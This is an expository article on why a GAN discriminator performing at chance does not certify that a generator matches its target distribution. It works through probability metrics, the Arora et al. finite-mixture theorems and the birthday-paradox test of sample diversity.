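# Why a discriminator that cannot tell two distributions apart does not certify that a generative model is close to its target

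## What would a discriminator at chance level show in the ideal case?

A generative model is trained on real examples of some kind of data, such as photographs, recordings or sentences, and produces new ones. The real examples come from an unknown probability distribution, the target distribution p, and the model's samples come from the output distribution q. In the strictest sense, the model has learned its task if q equals p. Nobody can check this directly for photographs, because nobody can write p down. Instead, researchers commonly train a classifier, called a discriminator, to separate the model's samples from real data. When the discriminator does no better than coin flipping, they often conclude that the model matches the data.

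There is a proof behind that conclusion, though it concerns a discriminator that no one can build. It dates from the work that introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two neural networks against each other. One of them, the generator, turns random noise (the seed) into a sample. The other is the discriminator D, which takes a sample x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training pulls a single quantity in opposite directions:

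V(D) = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

Updates to the discriminator raise V and updates to the generator lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to police and counterfeiters, whose rivalry improves both sides until nobody can tell the fake notes from the real ones.

If the generator succeeds perfectly, the discriminator ends up at chance level, an accuracy of 1/2 on an even mix of real and generated samples. Google's *GAN Training*, a course page for developers, states this implication, which is trivially true because no classifier can separate two identical distributions. In practice, people want the converse, that a discriminator at chance level means the generator has succeeded. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a chapter of an online textbook, opens with the question of whether a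 generator that fools the discriminator has learned to match p.

### Advantage and distance

The advantage of a discriminator is its average output on p minus its average output on q. If a discriminator outputs only 1 (real) or 0 (generated), its accuracy on balanced data is half the probability of a 1 on real samples plus half the probability of a 0 on generated ones. This equals 1/2 plus half the advantage, so an accuracy of 51% means an advantage of 0.02.

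Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest advantage that any function can reach. It ranges from 0 to 1 (some authors use twice this quantity). Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, give two equivalent forms. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. It is also the smallest probability that X and Y differ, over all joint distributions in which X follows p and Y follows q. The discriminator that attains TV outputs "real" exactly where p(x) exceeds q(x), and its accuracy, 1/2 + TV/2, is the best that any classifier can have.

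TV ignores how far apart two samples lie, but the Wasserstein distance W1 takes this into account. It is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn q into p. *From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2019) gives an example with ten shovelfuls of earth on four sites in a row. The sites start with 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls and must end with 1, 2, 4 and 3. This can be done by moving two shovelfuls from the first site to the second, two from the second to the third and one from the fourth to the third. Each shovelful moved travels one step, so the total is five steps, or an average of 0.5 per shovelful.

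W1 can also be defined as the largest gap between the averages of a function under p and under q, over all 1-Lipschitz functions. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Kantorovich and Rubinstein's duality theorem proves that the two definitions are equivalent. In Weng's example, one such function takes the values 2, 1, 0 and 1 at the four sites. Its average is 1.2 over the first arrangement and 0.7 over the second, so the gap is 0.5 again.

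Written this way, W1 differs from TV only in which functions it permits. Both are integral probability metrics, meaning that each is the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over a fixed class of functions. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that each such distance equals, with the sign reversed, the lowest risk that a classifier restricted to the class can achieve, under a loss that is linear in the classifier's score. The distance therefore measures how well discriminators in the class can do under this loss. If the class consists of neural networks of a given size, the distance is called the neural net distance, a name from Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*.

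Two more measures work with the ratio of p to q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples from p. It is zero only if p = q, it changes when p and q trade places, and it is infinite when q gives zero probability to a region that p reaches. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their even mixture m = (p + q)/2:

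JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.693 with natural logarithms. Dive into Deep Learning identifies it with the mutual information between a sample from the mixture and its source label, which is how much the sample reveals about where it came from.

### The proof for an unrestricted discriminator

Hold the generator fixed and let D be any function from samples to numbers between 0 and 1. The contribution of a single point x to V is

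p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

D can take any value at each x independently of its values elsewhere, so we can maximise V point by point. Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is the probability that x is real if it was drawn from an even mix of real and generated samples. The optimal output is 3/4 where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, and 1/2 where the two are equally dense.

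Now put this function back into V. With p + q = 2m, each of the two logarithms yields a −log 2, and what remains is

V = KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) − 2 log 2 = 2 JS(p, q) − 2 log 2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = q. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere has V = −2 log 2. If the best possible discriminator cannot exceed this value, JS is zero and the generator has reproduced the target distribution exactly. Likewise, if the best possible accuracy is 1/2, TV is zero, so p and q agree on the probability of every event.

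Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, later supplied a missing step in the argument by showing that the optimum is unique. If q has positive density almost everywhere, only p/(p + q) attains the maximum.

Let p be the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let q be the same distribution shifted by μ. Dive into Deep Learning gives the log of the density ratio as μ(μ/2 − x), so the optimal discriminator changes its classification at μ/2, the midpoint between the two means. For shifts of 1, 2 and 4, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.11, 0.34 and 0.63, and the best possible accuracy is 69%, 84% and 98%. The accuracy falls to 50% only as the shift shrinks to zero, so in this family of examples, an optimal discriminator at chance level does show that the two distributions match.

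### What the proof assumes

The proof allows the discriminator to be any function. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this, saying that they reasoned directly about probability densities, with models of infinite capacity. Biau and colleagues describe the unrestricted class of discriminators as an idealisation, because every discriminator used in practice has finitely many parameters.

It also treats the averages in V as exact, which would take unlimited samples from both p and q. Arora and colleagues observe that the ideal case requires a very expressive class of discriminators and a very large number of examples, and that neither condition holds in practice. They suspect that "large enough" may mean a number exponential in the dimension of the data.

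Finally, the proof evaluates V at its maximum, which a training run may never reach. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that training the discriminator to completion after every change to the generator would require too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. Their algorithm instead alternates between the two, with one discriminator step for each generator step in their experiments. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still ties the Jensen–Shannon reading of GAN training to the idealised setting in which the discriminator is optimal.

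What survives if the discriminator falls short of the optimum is a one-sided bound. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that a discriminator which is not optimal gives only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Since V(D) can never exceed 2 JS − 2 log 2, rearranging gives

JS(p, q) ≥ log 2 + V(D)/2.

A high V therefore proves that p and q differ and gives a lower bound on how much. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every input has V = −2 log 2, so the bound becomes JS ≥ 0, which holds for any two distributions. An untrained network whose outputs are close to 1/2 gives nearly the same uninformative bound. A discriminator's failure to tell samples apart is thus evidence that the distributions are the same only to the extent that we know the discriminator was good.

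### Near chance is weaker than at chance

Suppose all the conditions hold and the ideal discriminator's accuracy is 51%. The theorem about exact chance level no longer applies, and the guarantee that replaces it depends on how we measure the remaining difference between the distributions.

Let p put all its mass at the number 0, and let q move 2% of that mass to 1,000. The best discriminator answers "generated" at 1,000 and "real" at 0. It labels every real sample correctly but only 2% of the generated ones, so TV is 0.02 and the accuracy is 51%. But W1 is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and the model's mean is 20 when the true mean is 0. Putting the 2% at a million would raise W1 to 20,000 and leave the accuracy at 51%.

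Gibbs and Su cite a general version of this example from a textbook by the probabilist Richard Dudley. In it, a distribution has mass 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0. Its TV distance from the point mass at 0 is 1/n, which goes to 0 as n grows, while W1 stays at 1. So on an unbounded space, an accuracy above 50% puts no upper bound on W1, however close to 50% it is.

On a bounded set there is a ceiling. If no two points lie further apart than D, the diameter of the set, then

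W1 ≤ D × TV.

W1 is at most D times TV because, by the definition of TV through coordinated draws, X and Y can be drawn so that they differ with probability TV, and when they differ they are at most D apart. Image data are bounded, so the inequality applies, but D can be large. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1, which makes D about 111 in Euclidean distance. An ideal discriminator at 51% accuracy then limits W1 to about 2.2, which may or may not be small enough, depending on what the images are for.

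Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite even when the best discriminator is close to chance. Suppose q omits a region that holds 2% of p and matches p in proportion everywhere else. The best accuracy is again 51%, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because p is positive where q is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe this as characteristic of KL(p‖q), which gives an extremely high penalty when the generator fails to cover parts of the data. KL(q‖p) is only about 0.02 here.

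In this example, the optimal discriminator outputs p/(p + q). On everything the generator can produce, q is p/0.98, so the output is a constant 0.495. On the missing region, which contains one real sample in fifty, the output is 1. Averaged over all samples, the accuracy is 51%, which looks like guessing. If the missing region contains the rare cases the data was collected to capture, that figure is misleading, because the generator fails on them completely. The effect persists when much more is missing. Dive into Deep Learning considers a generator that reproduces one of two equally common, separate clusters and drops the other. Even with half of the data missing, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22, under a third of its maximum, and the best accuracy is 75%.

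KL is not the right measure for every purpose. A small KL guarantees a weak discriminator, by Pinsker's inequality, 2 TV² ≤ KL. But the same textbook gives an example of a very poor model that scores well on likelihood, the criterion that corresponds to minimising KL(p‖q). A model that outputs real data 1% of the time and noise 99% of the time has an average log-likelihood at most log 100, about 4.6 nats, below that of p itself. This gap is negligible for images, whose log-likelihoods run to thousands of nats. Yet if the noise looks nothing like the data, an ideal discriminator separates the two distributions with about 99.5% accuracy.

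### Easy to separate and still close

Conversely, a discriminator can be perfectly accurate when the two distributions are very close in W1. If the real distribution is a point mass at 0 and the generated one is a point mass at 0.001, the rule "real if x is below 0.0005" is always right, so accuracy is 100% and TV is 1. W1 is only 0.001, because that is how far the mass has to travel. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses point masses to argue that TV can be too crude a measure, since it equals 1 for any two that do not coincide. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a version in the plane, with uniform distributions on two parallel line segments at distance θ. W1 equals θ, so it shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other, while TV stays at 1, JS at log 2 and KL at infinity until the segments coincide.

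TV can stay large while W1 goes to zero even when the two distributions overlap. Madras and Sezer (2011), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, compare the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with one whose density is 1 + sin(2πnx), a flat line with n ripples on it. TV is 1/π, about 0.32, for every n, which corresponds to a best accuracy of 66%. W1 is 1/(2πn), which goes to zero as the ripples get finer because the extra mass in each crest only has to move to the trough next to it. The discriminator that attains TV can switch between 0 and 1 at every ripple, but a 1-Lipschitz function can change only slightly over so short a distance, so its average is nearly the same under both distributions.

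Arjovsky and Bottou argued that trained GANs resemble the parallel segments. A GAN's random seed usually has far fewer dimensions than the data, which confines the generator's output to a thin surface in the space of all images. There is good evidence that real images also concentrate near such a surface. Two thin surfaces in general position meet, if at all, in a set of probability zero, and Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, however close the surfaces are. They tested this on a DCGAN, a GAN made of convolutional networks, after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy went to 100%, sometimes within 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples looked remarkably good.

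The table sets the examples side by side, with p as the first distribution in each pair.

| Pair of distributions | Best accuracy | JS | KL(p‖q) | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at 0; 2% of it moved to 1,000 | 51% | 0.007 | 0.02 | 20 |
| p; the same without a region holding 2% of p | 51% | 0.007 | infinite | depends on where the region lies |
| Point mass at 0; point mass at 0.001 | 100% | 0.693 | infinite | 0.001 |
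| Uniform; uniform with 1,000 ripples | 66% | 0.089 | 0.69 | 0.00016 |

By W1, the pair that a discriminator separates perfectly is twenty thousand times closer than the first pair, on which it barely does better than chance. "Close" has no meaning here until one names a metric. Arjovsky and colleagues showed how the measures are related for sequences of distributions on a compact space, such as images with bounded pixel values. If KL goes to zero in either direction, so do TV and JS. TV and JS always go to zero together, and when they do, so does W1. None of the one-way implications reverses. As an ideal discriminator's accuracy approaches 50% on such a space, W1 therefore goes to zero, but KL may remain infinite throughout.

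### What exactly failed?

The sentence "the discriminator could not tell them apart" can stand for three different claims:

- **This discriminator failed.** One particular network, after one particular training run, has an advantage near zero.
- **No discriminator in this class succeeds.** The largest advantage within a stated class, for example all networks of one architecture, is near zero. Equivalently, the integral probability metric for that class is small.
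- **No discriminator succeeds.** The largest advantage of any function is near zero, which is to say that TV is small.

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof starts from the claim that no discriminator succeeds. That claim implies the other two but follows from neither. A single discriminator's failure implies little about the distributions, since a network that outputs 1/2 for every input fails on every pair.

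A whole class of discriminators can fail to distinguish two very different distributions. Let p put half its mass at −1 and half at +1, and let q put all its mass at 0. Suppose the only permitted discriminators are straight lines of the form D(x) = 1/2 + ax. Each has an average output of 1/2 on both distributions, so its advantage is zero, and no amount of training or data will change that. The function D(x) = x², which is outside this class, separates the distributions perfectly because it outputs 1 on all of p and 0 on all of q. Networks are a far richer class than straight lines, but limiting their size still restricts the class, so two distributions can differ greatly without any permitted network detecting it.

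An experiment supports only the weakest claim, that this discriminator failed to tell p from q. To conclude that every discriminator in its class would fail, we need reason to think that training came close to the best member of the class and that there were enough samples to trust its score. To conclude that no function could tell them apart, we need to know something about p and q themselves. For many GANs, what is known suggests the opposite. If Arjovsky and Bottou are right that p and q lie on thin surfaces, a perfect discriminator exists for nearly every such model, and an accuracy near 50% mostly reflects the limits of the trained discriminator.

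## How can a generator with few distinct outputs fool every network of a given size?

It is much harder to see what a class of neural networks misses than what straight lines miss, but Arora and colleagues proved that a very simple generator can fool any class whose networks have a bounded size. The generator keeps a fixed list of samples from the target distribution p and outputs one of them at random each time. Each output is flawless because it is a real sample from p, but q covers only the samples on the list, while p may cover vastly more.

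Let each discriminator have n parameters (its adjustable weights) and outputs between 0 and 1, and let the list consist of m independent draws from p. With high probability, no discriminator in the class has an advantage above ε once

m ≥ c n log(Ln/ε) / ε².

Here c is a universal constant, and L bounds how fast a discriminator's output changes as its weights change. L can be exponential in the number of layers, but only its logarithm enters the formula. Doubling n roughly doubles the length of the list, and halving ε makes it about four times as long. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension of the data or on how many different samples p can produce. The same list can still be far from p in W1 or the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

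### The proof

Take a single discriminator D, fixed before anyone draws the list. Its average output on q is its average over m independent draws from p, so it is an estimate of D's average output on p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of such estimates, gives

Pr(the two averages differ by more than t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

This is the principle behind opinion polls. A poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

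In practice, training selects the discriminator after the generator has produced its outputs, and it searches for the network on which the list is least representative. The list therefore has to be representative for all the discriminators at once. If the class contains K functions, the union bound implies that the probability of the list failing for at least one of them is at most 2K exp(−2mt²), the sum of the K separate bounds. Because this bound falls exponentially in m, m only has to grow with the logarithm of K, and doubling K requires only about 0.35/t² more points.

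Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so a sum over all of them would be useless. Arora and colleagues instead use a finite net, a set of weight settings chosen so that every permitted setting lies within ε/(8L) of one in the set. Changing the weights by that little moves the output on any input by at most ε/8, so the averages on p and q each move by at most ε/8. If every network in the net has an advantage of at most ε/4, then every network in the class has an advantage of at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2, which is better than required. The net needs at most about (Ln/ε)ⁿ settings, up to a constant factor in the exponent, which is roughly the number given by rounding each of the n weights to a fine grid. The logarithm of this size gives the n log(Ln/ε) in the formula, and the 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

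The argument predates GANs. *Sparse Pseudorandom Distributions* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) applied Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound to bit strings, with Boolean circuits as the discriminators. The proof needed no net because there are only finitely many circuits of a given size. It showed that a negligible fraction of all strings of a given length can pass for the uniform distribution against every circuit up to a certain size.

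### A worked example

Suppose that each sample is a string of 1,000 bits and that the target is uniform on all 2^1000 such strings, about 10^301 of them. The discriminators share one architecture with 10,000 weights, and each weight takes up 8 bits. Since 80,000 bits specify a discriminator completely, the class has at most 2^80,000 members. To keep every advantage at or below 0.05, it is enough that

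2 × 2^80,000 × exp(−2m × 0.05²) < 1,

which means m > 80,001 × ln 2 / 0.005, or about 11.09 million. With 11.1 million strings, the probability of an unlucky list is already below 10^−20. So nearly every list of that length works, and against it the best discriminator in the class has an accuracy of at most 52.5%.

q is far from p by any of the usual measures. The generator can produce only 11.1 million of the 10^301 possible strings, so the total variation distance differs from 1 only in the 294th decimal place. For W1, the distance between two strings is the number of coordinates in which they differ. Two random strings differ in about 500 of their 1,000 coordinates, and a typical target string differs from the nearest of the generator's outputs in about 416.

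The distance from a string to the nearest output is a 1-Lipschitz function. It averages about 416 on p and is always 0 on q, so W1 is at least 416. A generator that always produced the same string would have a W1 of 500, so having 11 million outputs reduces W1 by at most about a sixth.

The same function, divided by 1,000 to bring it between 0 and 1, would have an advantage of 0.416 as a discriminator. A lookup that checks whether a string is on the list would have an advantage of almost 1. Neither can belong to the class, because the union bound rules out any member with an advantage above 0.05. The lookup needs too much memory: its list takes up 11.1 billion bits, and a discriminator with 80,000 bits of weights has room for only 80 strings. Goldreich and Krawczyk similarly note that a circuit big enough to contain all the generator's outputs can tell them from random strings.

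Eleven million strings are enough, but the proof does not show that the generator needs that many. Some discriminators in such a class can distinguish a much shorter list from the target without storing any of its strings. Among 40,000 random strings, chance alone makes the share of ones in each coordinate slightly more or less than half. A typical output agrees with the more common bit in about 502 coordinates, while a target string agrees in about 500. A discriminator that counts these agreements and classifies a string as generated when the count is above 500 has an advantage of about 0.05 and needs only 1,000 weights. If the architecture can do this count, a random list must be longer than about 40,000 strings to keep the advantage below 0.05. For 11.1 million strings, the same method yields an advantage of only 0.003.

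Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, describe the general mechanism as overfitting. A network detects low variety by fitting chance details of the generator's few distinct outputs, and a larger network can do this for more outputs.

### Why more real data does not help

Showing the discriminator more real samples would not expose the generator, because the advantage in the theorem already uses the exact average over p, as though the discriminator had unlimited data. Even if the discriminator in the worked example trained on all 2^1000 strings, no setting of its weights would have an advantage above 0.05. More data makes it easier to find the best network in the class, but that network's advantage stays the same. Arora and colleagues note that their proof still holds if the discriminator takes many more samples from p.

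Giving the generator more training data also has limited use. A generator that reproduces only a subset of a large training set will be within ε of the full set in neural net distance if the subset has about as many examples as the formula requires. Examples beyond that number can lower the distance that training tries to minimise by at most about ε, even if they show parts of the target that the subset lacks.

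Arora and colleagues derived the result from a theorem showing that the neural net distance can be estimated from finite samples. For any two distributions, the distance between samples of m points each is within ε of the distance between the distributions, provided m is as large as the formula requires. The guarantee covers every generator that appears during a training run, unless the number of steps is exponential in n. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a similar bound that depends only on the discriminator class and holds however large the generator is.

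The discriminators cannot detect the missing variety for the same reason that their scores are reliable. If no discriminator in the class can tell m samples from p, then none can tell p from a generator that outputs only those m samples. In a review of earlier work, Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, describe the choice of class as a compromise, because too large a class generalises poorly and too small a class discriminates too little.

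### The outputs need not be training examples

The proof only requires the generator's list to consist of independent draws from p. These can be new samples that appear in neither the training set nor the held-out test data. A generator that memorised enough training examples would also fool the class.

Researchers commonly check that a model has not memorised its data by measuring how far its outputs lie from their nearest neighbours in the training set. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?*, a set of lecture notes by Aiylam, Alam and Wang (2018), discusses this heuristic among others. In the worked example, the outputs were chosen to lie exactly as far from the training strings as fresh target strings do. A model can therefore pass the check and still have almost none of the target's variety.

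Inspecting the samples one at a time does not reveal the problem either, since each is genuine. Arora and colleagues suggest that people might be fooled in a similar way. If the visual cortex works like a network of moderate size, a small neural net distance could in principle be enough for images to look realistic, even if the generator has not learned the distribution. This is a conjecture about the brain, and the theorem does not depend on it.

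### An equilibrium with the discriminator at one half

So far the generator's list was given. In a GAN, the generator competes with a discriminator that keeps adapting to it, and it is not obvious that this contest has an equilibrium. Arora and colleagues proved that there is an ε-approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input. Neither side can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone. The generator in this equilibrium is a mixture of T networks, one of which is picked at random to produce each sample. T is n log(n/ε)/ε², up to constants and some further factors inside the logarithm.

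A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 gets the payoff for pure guessing, whatever the generator does. The proof has to show that some finite mixture of generators keeps every discriminator in the class from doing much better. It assumes that for any point there is a generator network whose outputs all fall close to that point. An infinite mixture of such networks, one for each point drawn from p, can be made arbitrarily close to p in W1, so a discriminator whose output changes only gradually with its input gains almost nothing against it. The finite net and union bound, applied earlier to sample points and now to networks, show that T networks drawn at random from this mixture do almost as well against every discriminator in the class.

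*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) connects this step to a general theorem about two-player zero-sum games. If the opponent has N strategies, a player can get within ε of the best result by mixing only about (log N)/ε² of their own.

The mixture can also be a single network, with one more layer and, up to logarithmic factors, about n² parameters for a fixed ε. The network uses one random number from its seed, whose range is divided into T equally likely intervals, one for each generator. All T generators run in parallel, and a large negative input switches off every generator except the one whose interval contains the number.

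The proof works for any target distribution. Arora and colleagues had asked whether it was luck that fairly compact generators so often won against real data, and they concluded that luck may not be needed. But this also makes a win poor evidence that the generator is close to its target. For every target, a possible outcome is that the discriminator outputs 1/2 and can gain almost nothing by changing, while the generator may consist of only T networks that each produce nearly the same sample every time.

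The theorem also led to a training method in which several generators and several discriminators learn together. With five of each, the method reached 7.72 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as measured by the Inception Score, which uses a pretrained classifier to measure the quality and variety of images. A single GAN with five times as many parameters as the basic version reached 7.34. This is reasonable evidence that mixtures are useful in practice, but it hardly tests the theorem, which requires vastly more than five generators.

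### How far the argument reaches

These results show that bad solutions exist but do not show that training finds them. Zhao illustrates the difference with a game in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients simultaneously, they circle that point without settling there. With steps of size η, their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. Real GAN training is more complicated, and the existence of an equilibrium, good or bad, is weak evidence about where training will end. Aiylam and colleagues say they would like a proof that training avoids these degenerate solutions, but they rely on empirical checks instead. As of 2026, Zhao still lists the convergence of realistic GAN training as an open question.

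Memory is another limitation. The list in the worked example takes up 1.4 gigabytes, about 140,000 times as much as the discriminator's 10 kilobytes of weights. A generator the same size as the discriminator could not store a random list that long, although it might be able to compute a suitable one from a short formula.

A generator that fools every network of a given size can have many distinct outputs or few, so a low neural net distance does not show how varied its output is. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that a circuit somewhat larger than the discriminating circuits can imitate any target close enough to uniform while matching its entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

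"Few" is also a relative term. For the same advantage of 0.05, the bound requires 1.1 billion outputs when the discriminator has a million 8-bit weights, and 44 billion when it has ten million 32-bit weights. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 images, so a generator trained on it could produce twenty thousand times as many distinct images as it had seen and still not exceed the smaller of these numbers. Someone who generated a few thousand images would be unlikely to notice a repeat. The bound therefore allows a collapse that is enormous relative to the target but invisible in everyday use. It does not imply that a GAN with a large discriminator will visibly repeat itself.

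When a measure uses a limited number of samples, that number constrains it more than the size of the network does. Gulrajani and colleagues point out that if m samples from a model always suffice to estimate its score with an error below ε, then a list of m² outputs can replace the model and change its true score by less than 2ε. This is because m random picks from a list of m² items contain no repeat more than half the time, and without a repeat they look just like m fresh samples. An evaluation that uses 10,000 samples can thus miss a collapse to 100 million outputs. They add that natural targets may contain around 10^50 distinct points, so no test based on samples alone could establish that a model covers them all.

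A trained network can do well against lists much shorter than the bound. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a convolutional network as an independent critic and used its success at separating generated from real images as a score, with lower values better. They compared a GAN with a "model" that merely replayed its training set. Measured against the training images, the replay was almost perfect, scoring 0.00017 to the GAN's 12.8. Measured against held-out images, the replay scored 14.7 and the GAN 12.9, so the critic had detected the replay's lack of variety. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020), however, concludes that neural net divergences are not robust against memorisation. The theorem is consistent with both results, because it gives a length at which a list is certain to fool every network in the class and does not cover shorter lists.

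Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for duplicates among generated samples to test whether trained GANs exploit the "loophole" the theorem permits. The variety of the output grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, which is roughly what one would expect if the discriminator's capacity were the limit.

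## Did GANs whose discriminators were fooled learn their targets?

The discriminator's loss curve is an unreliable measure of a GAN's progress, though people often read it as one. In the original GAN, the loss is −V, which equals 2 log 2, about 1.39, when the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample. A curve that settles near 1.39 matches the equilibrium value in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof, but it does not show that training has reached that equilibrium. Each point on the curve is the loss of a single, partly trained discriminator against the generator at that step, not the maximum of V over the discriminator class. If the two networks improve at the same rate, the curve stays flat while the samples get better. It also stays flat if both have stopped learning. Manisha and Gujar (2018), in their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, warn that loss curves do not indicate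 convergence and that the loss can diverge while the generator produces realistic images.

Keeping the discriminator near its optimum also gets harder as the generator improves. In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) observed that the gradient with respect to the discriminator's weights shrinks as generated samples approach real ones. The discriminator then needs more steps to get back near its optimum after each change in the generator, but training usually allows it a fixed number. They conclude that it must fall behind, though they prove this only for a linear discriminator. If it does fall behind, the loss is least informative late in training, when people most want to rely on it.

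The discriminator's loss in BigGAN, a large GAN trained on the ImageNet photographs, was misleading in a different way. *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, an online discussion post, quotes the BigGAN developers' report that this loss approached zero during training and jumped when the generator collapsed. That jump could be mistaken for a sign that the generator had begun to fool the discriminator. Before the collapse, the discriminator's accuracy on the training images was above 98%, and the developers suspected that it had memorised them.

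Memorising is easy because two finite samples from continuous distributions p and q almost never share a point, even if p and q are identical. Thanh-Tung and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer can separate any two such samples. The number of weights it needs is proportional to the number of points times their dimension. For real data sets, that is at most hundreds of millions of weights, comparable to the discriminators in use.

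A more meaningful test is to freeze the generator, train a new discriminator until it stops improving, and score it on unseen samples. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, did this for two targets simple enough to check, a circle and a spiral in the plane. After 500 training iterations, W1 and the neural net distance measured by the new discriminators were both large, and they fell together as the generator approached its target. Bai and colleagues point out that on real data people tune the training to keep the generator and discriminator in balance, so the reported loss is often not this distance.

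### The birthday test

A new discriminator can show that p and q differ, but not how much of the target is missing. Arora and Zhang, in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, therefore measured variety directly, using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In the same way, s samples form about s²/2 pairs. If a generator picks uniformly from N images, then

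Pr(at least one duplicate) ≈ 1 − exp(−s²/(2N)).

The probability that a batch of s samples contains a duplicate reaches one half when s is about 1.18 √N. If half the batches of size s contain a duplicate, that suggests N is about 0.72 s², which Arora and Zhang round up to s².

A GAN with a continuous seed almost never repeats an image pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program draws s samples and picks out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person decides whether any pair shows the same image. For faces, which are all centred and aligned, the program compares pixels. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it compares the internal features of a trained classifier. A better measure of similarity could only find more duplicates, which would lower the estimate of N.

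The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous range. A batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 60% of the time, although the number of distinct images is huge. They argue that such lopsided output would itself be a failure, which seems right. But the test still measures an effective number of images and cannot bound the true number.

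They ran the test on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 celebrities. Batches of about 400 samples from a DCGAN contained a duplicate at least half the time, and batches of 640 did so 90% of the time. This suggests that the generator produced at most about 160,000 distinct faces. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to seeds, needed batches of 1,000 for a duplicate to appear at least half the time, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not match their nearest neighbours in the training set, so the generators had not simply memorised it.

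Whether these numbers are small depends on what they are compared with. Manisha and Gujar give a higher figure for DCGAN, 640,000, from the 2018 version of the study, which would be about three times the size of the training set. Webster (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, calls the test crude and concludes from it that the support could be quite large relative to the training data. Arora and Zhang instead compare the support with the variety of human faces. They note that most of us know several thousand people, and that the only doubles among them are twins. Three thousand acquaintances form 4.5 million pairs, so even a million faces is probably too few to match that variety, without counting differences in pose, lighting and expression.

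On CIFAR-10 they tested a Stacked GAN, then the best generator for these images by Inception Score, separately for each class.

| Batch size with a duplicate more than half the time | Classes | Implied number of distinct images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | automobile, frog | 2,500 |
| 100 | cat, truck | 10,000 |
| 200 | horse | 40,000 |
| 300 | dog | 90,000 |
| 500 | aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 250,000 |

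CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs of each class, so the generator's cars and frogs were less varied than the data it was imitating.

The test works poorly when the generated images are bad. The most similar pairs from a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10 were mostly shapeless blobs. The most similar pairs from a DCGAN trained on three million bedroom photographs shared a noise pattern that corrupted 43 of 900 samples. Without those samples, even the closest pairs did not look alike, so the test found no lack of variety among the uncorrupted bedrooms.

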